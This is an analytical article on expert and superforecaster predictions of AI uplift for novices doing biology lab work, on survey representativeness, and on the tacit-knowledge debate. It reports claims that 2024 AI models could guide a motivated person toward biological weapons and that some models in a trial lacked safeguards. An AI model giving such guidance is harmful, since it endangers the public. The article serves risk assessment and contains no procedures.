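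*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no significant uplift, meaning improvement from access to AI. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group had slightly higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks.

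Before the results came out, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report these median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
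| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least accurate, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time.

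The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices, expecting 30% to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate. Going by the medians, they thought AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while superforecasters thought AI would double it. The virologists were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters about how much AI would help, though less accurate about how many people would succeed.

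The result made forecasters slightly less worried. Before the trial, their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result. The median fell to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it and 9 raising it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

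Their median forecast would change to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. But they did not expect this soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These could easily be underestimates too, given how wrong forecasters were about the virology test.

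This group's starting estimate of 0.3% is surprisingly low, because AI had already passed the virology test and the experts in the earlier study had said that this would put the risk at 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect, since the second panel had a different mix of people and its question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks, but the two medians show no sign of a fivefold increase. Some forecasters may not have heard about the test result, or may have been counting on safeguards. They may also have found a high score less alarming once AI had achieved it and no disaster had followed.

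### How well do these experts represent their field?

FRI invited about 1,500 experts to take part in the 2025 study, and 46 (about 3%) completed it, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. FRI told people the study would take 5 to 15 hours, which must have put off many scientists. Those who agreed were probably more interested in AI's effect on biological risk than their colleagues, and perhaps more worried about it.

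Selection bias was a bigger problem in FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Only 14 participants counted as experts on biological risk, and 8 of them were graduate students. FRI had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so Bridget Williams warns against treating the group as representative.

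Tournament participants estimated the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, by 2050. The experts' median estimate was 8% and the superforecasters' was 1.5%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers when FRI asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route.

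A small European study seems to have found the opposite. In 2024, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues consulted 13 biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, out of 25 they had contacted, for *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats* (2026). The experts ranked naturally occurring pathogens first among five biological threats and the deliberate release of genetically modified pathogens last.

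The last-place ranking does not show that they dismissed engineered viruses, because something has to come last. Of the 12 who answered the online survey, 8 thought synthetic biological weapons might become more relevant than conventional ones within ten years.

People who work in national security are a third group, alongside AI researchers and biologists. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. 87% were current or former US government employees. Only 25 answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons, and most of those 25 specialized in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

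In that section, 70% of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. By 52% to 12%, they thought AI helps attackers more than defenders. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI will worsen the "dual-use" problem in biology, where the same research can do good or harm.

The last of these questions most closely matches the 2023 survey because it also asked people to choose a level of concern, and its 64% is not far below the 2023 survey's 73%. But 64% is only about 16 of 25 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 19 points, and this sample was not random because the team recruited through professional networks. The questions were also worded differently, so the two figures are only weak evidence that the groups feel similarly.

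### How a low forecast fits with strong concern

The forecasts are for one year, while the 2023 survey asked about thirty. If the yearly risk is p and stays constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in thirty years is:

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

For p = 0.3% this is about 9%, and for p = 1.5% it is about 36%. Many people would say a 9% chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths deserves substantial concern, and some would say extreme concern. An AI researcher who expressed "substantial concern" and a biosecurity expert who wrote down 0.3% could therefore agree completely about the risk.

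This is only an illustration. FRI asked about 2028, and the risk could rise with better AI or fall with better defences. The figures also cover all human-caused epidemics, including accidents that have nothing to do with AI. For deliberate attacks by lone individuals, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives estimates of 0.15% to 1.0% a year, depending on how much AI helps.

The Delphi study's figure of 21% for a catastrophe involving weapons or cyberattacks by late 2030 looks much harder to reconcile with 0.3% a year, or 1.5% over five years. But much of the 21% may reflect cyberattacks and financial losses rather than epidemics.

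Forecasters also disagree more than the medians show. In the survey before the laboratory trial, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If the risk were the same every year, those figures would add up to about 0.15% and 26% over thirty years. People at the low end might well have chosen "a little concern" on the AI researchers' scale, and people at the high end "extreme concern". A proper comparison with the 73% would need the share of biosecurity experts who would choose each level, which nobody has published.

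### The dispute over laboratory skill

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. If making a virus depends on it, even a chatbot that explains every step perfectly may not enable someone to make one.

Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that people overstate this barrier and that relying on it creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complicated chemistry to build a bomb. They argue that words can convey much of what such a project requires, and that AI can supply those words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide a motivated person.

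One specialist in the Institute for Security and Technology survey took the opposite view, calling AI-designed pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but saying that design mattered much less than being able to grow, store and spread a pathogen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that many others also saw design as the easy part. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not see why a government or terrorist group would choose a weapon that is so hard to aim when so many others are available.

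The laboratory trial is the more direct evidence, because it measured what people did with AI's advice, while Brent and McKelvey judged the advice itself. About 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had all the materials and some of the AI models lacked safeguards. This suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier in mid-2025, though not a complete one, since nine people succeeded with very little instruction. The trial cannot show how much AI would help someone with some laboratory training, or how much newer models would help anyone.

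The dispute is not simply between AI researchers and biologists. Brent, who thinks the danger is already here, is a molecular biologist. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review by AI researchers, concludes that existing studies of the danger are at an early stage and "often speculative". The virologists in FRI's survey gave novices the highest chance of succeeding, though they might have been expected to stress how hard their work is.

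Biosecurity experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to pass the virology test years later than it did, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory trial more than it did. AI researchers may well overestimate the help to novices too, but nobody appears to have asked a group of them to predict the trial's results.
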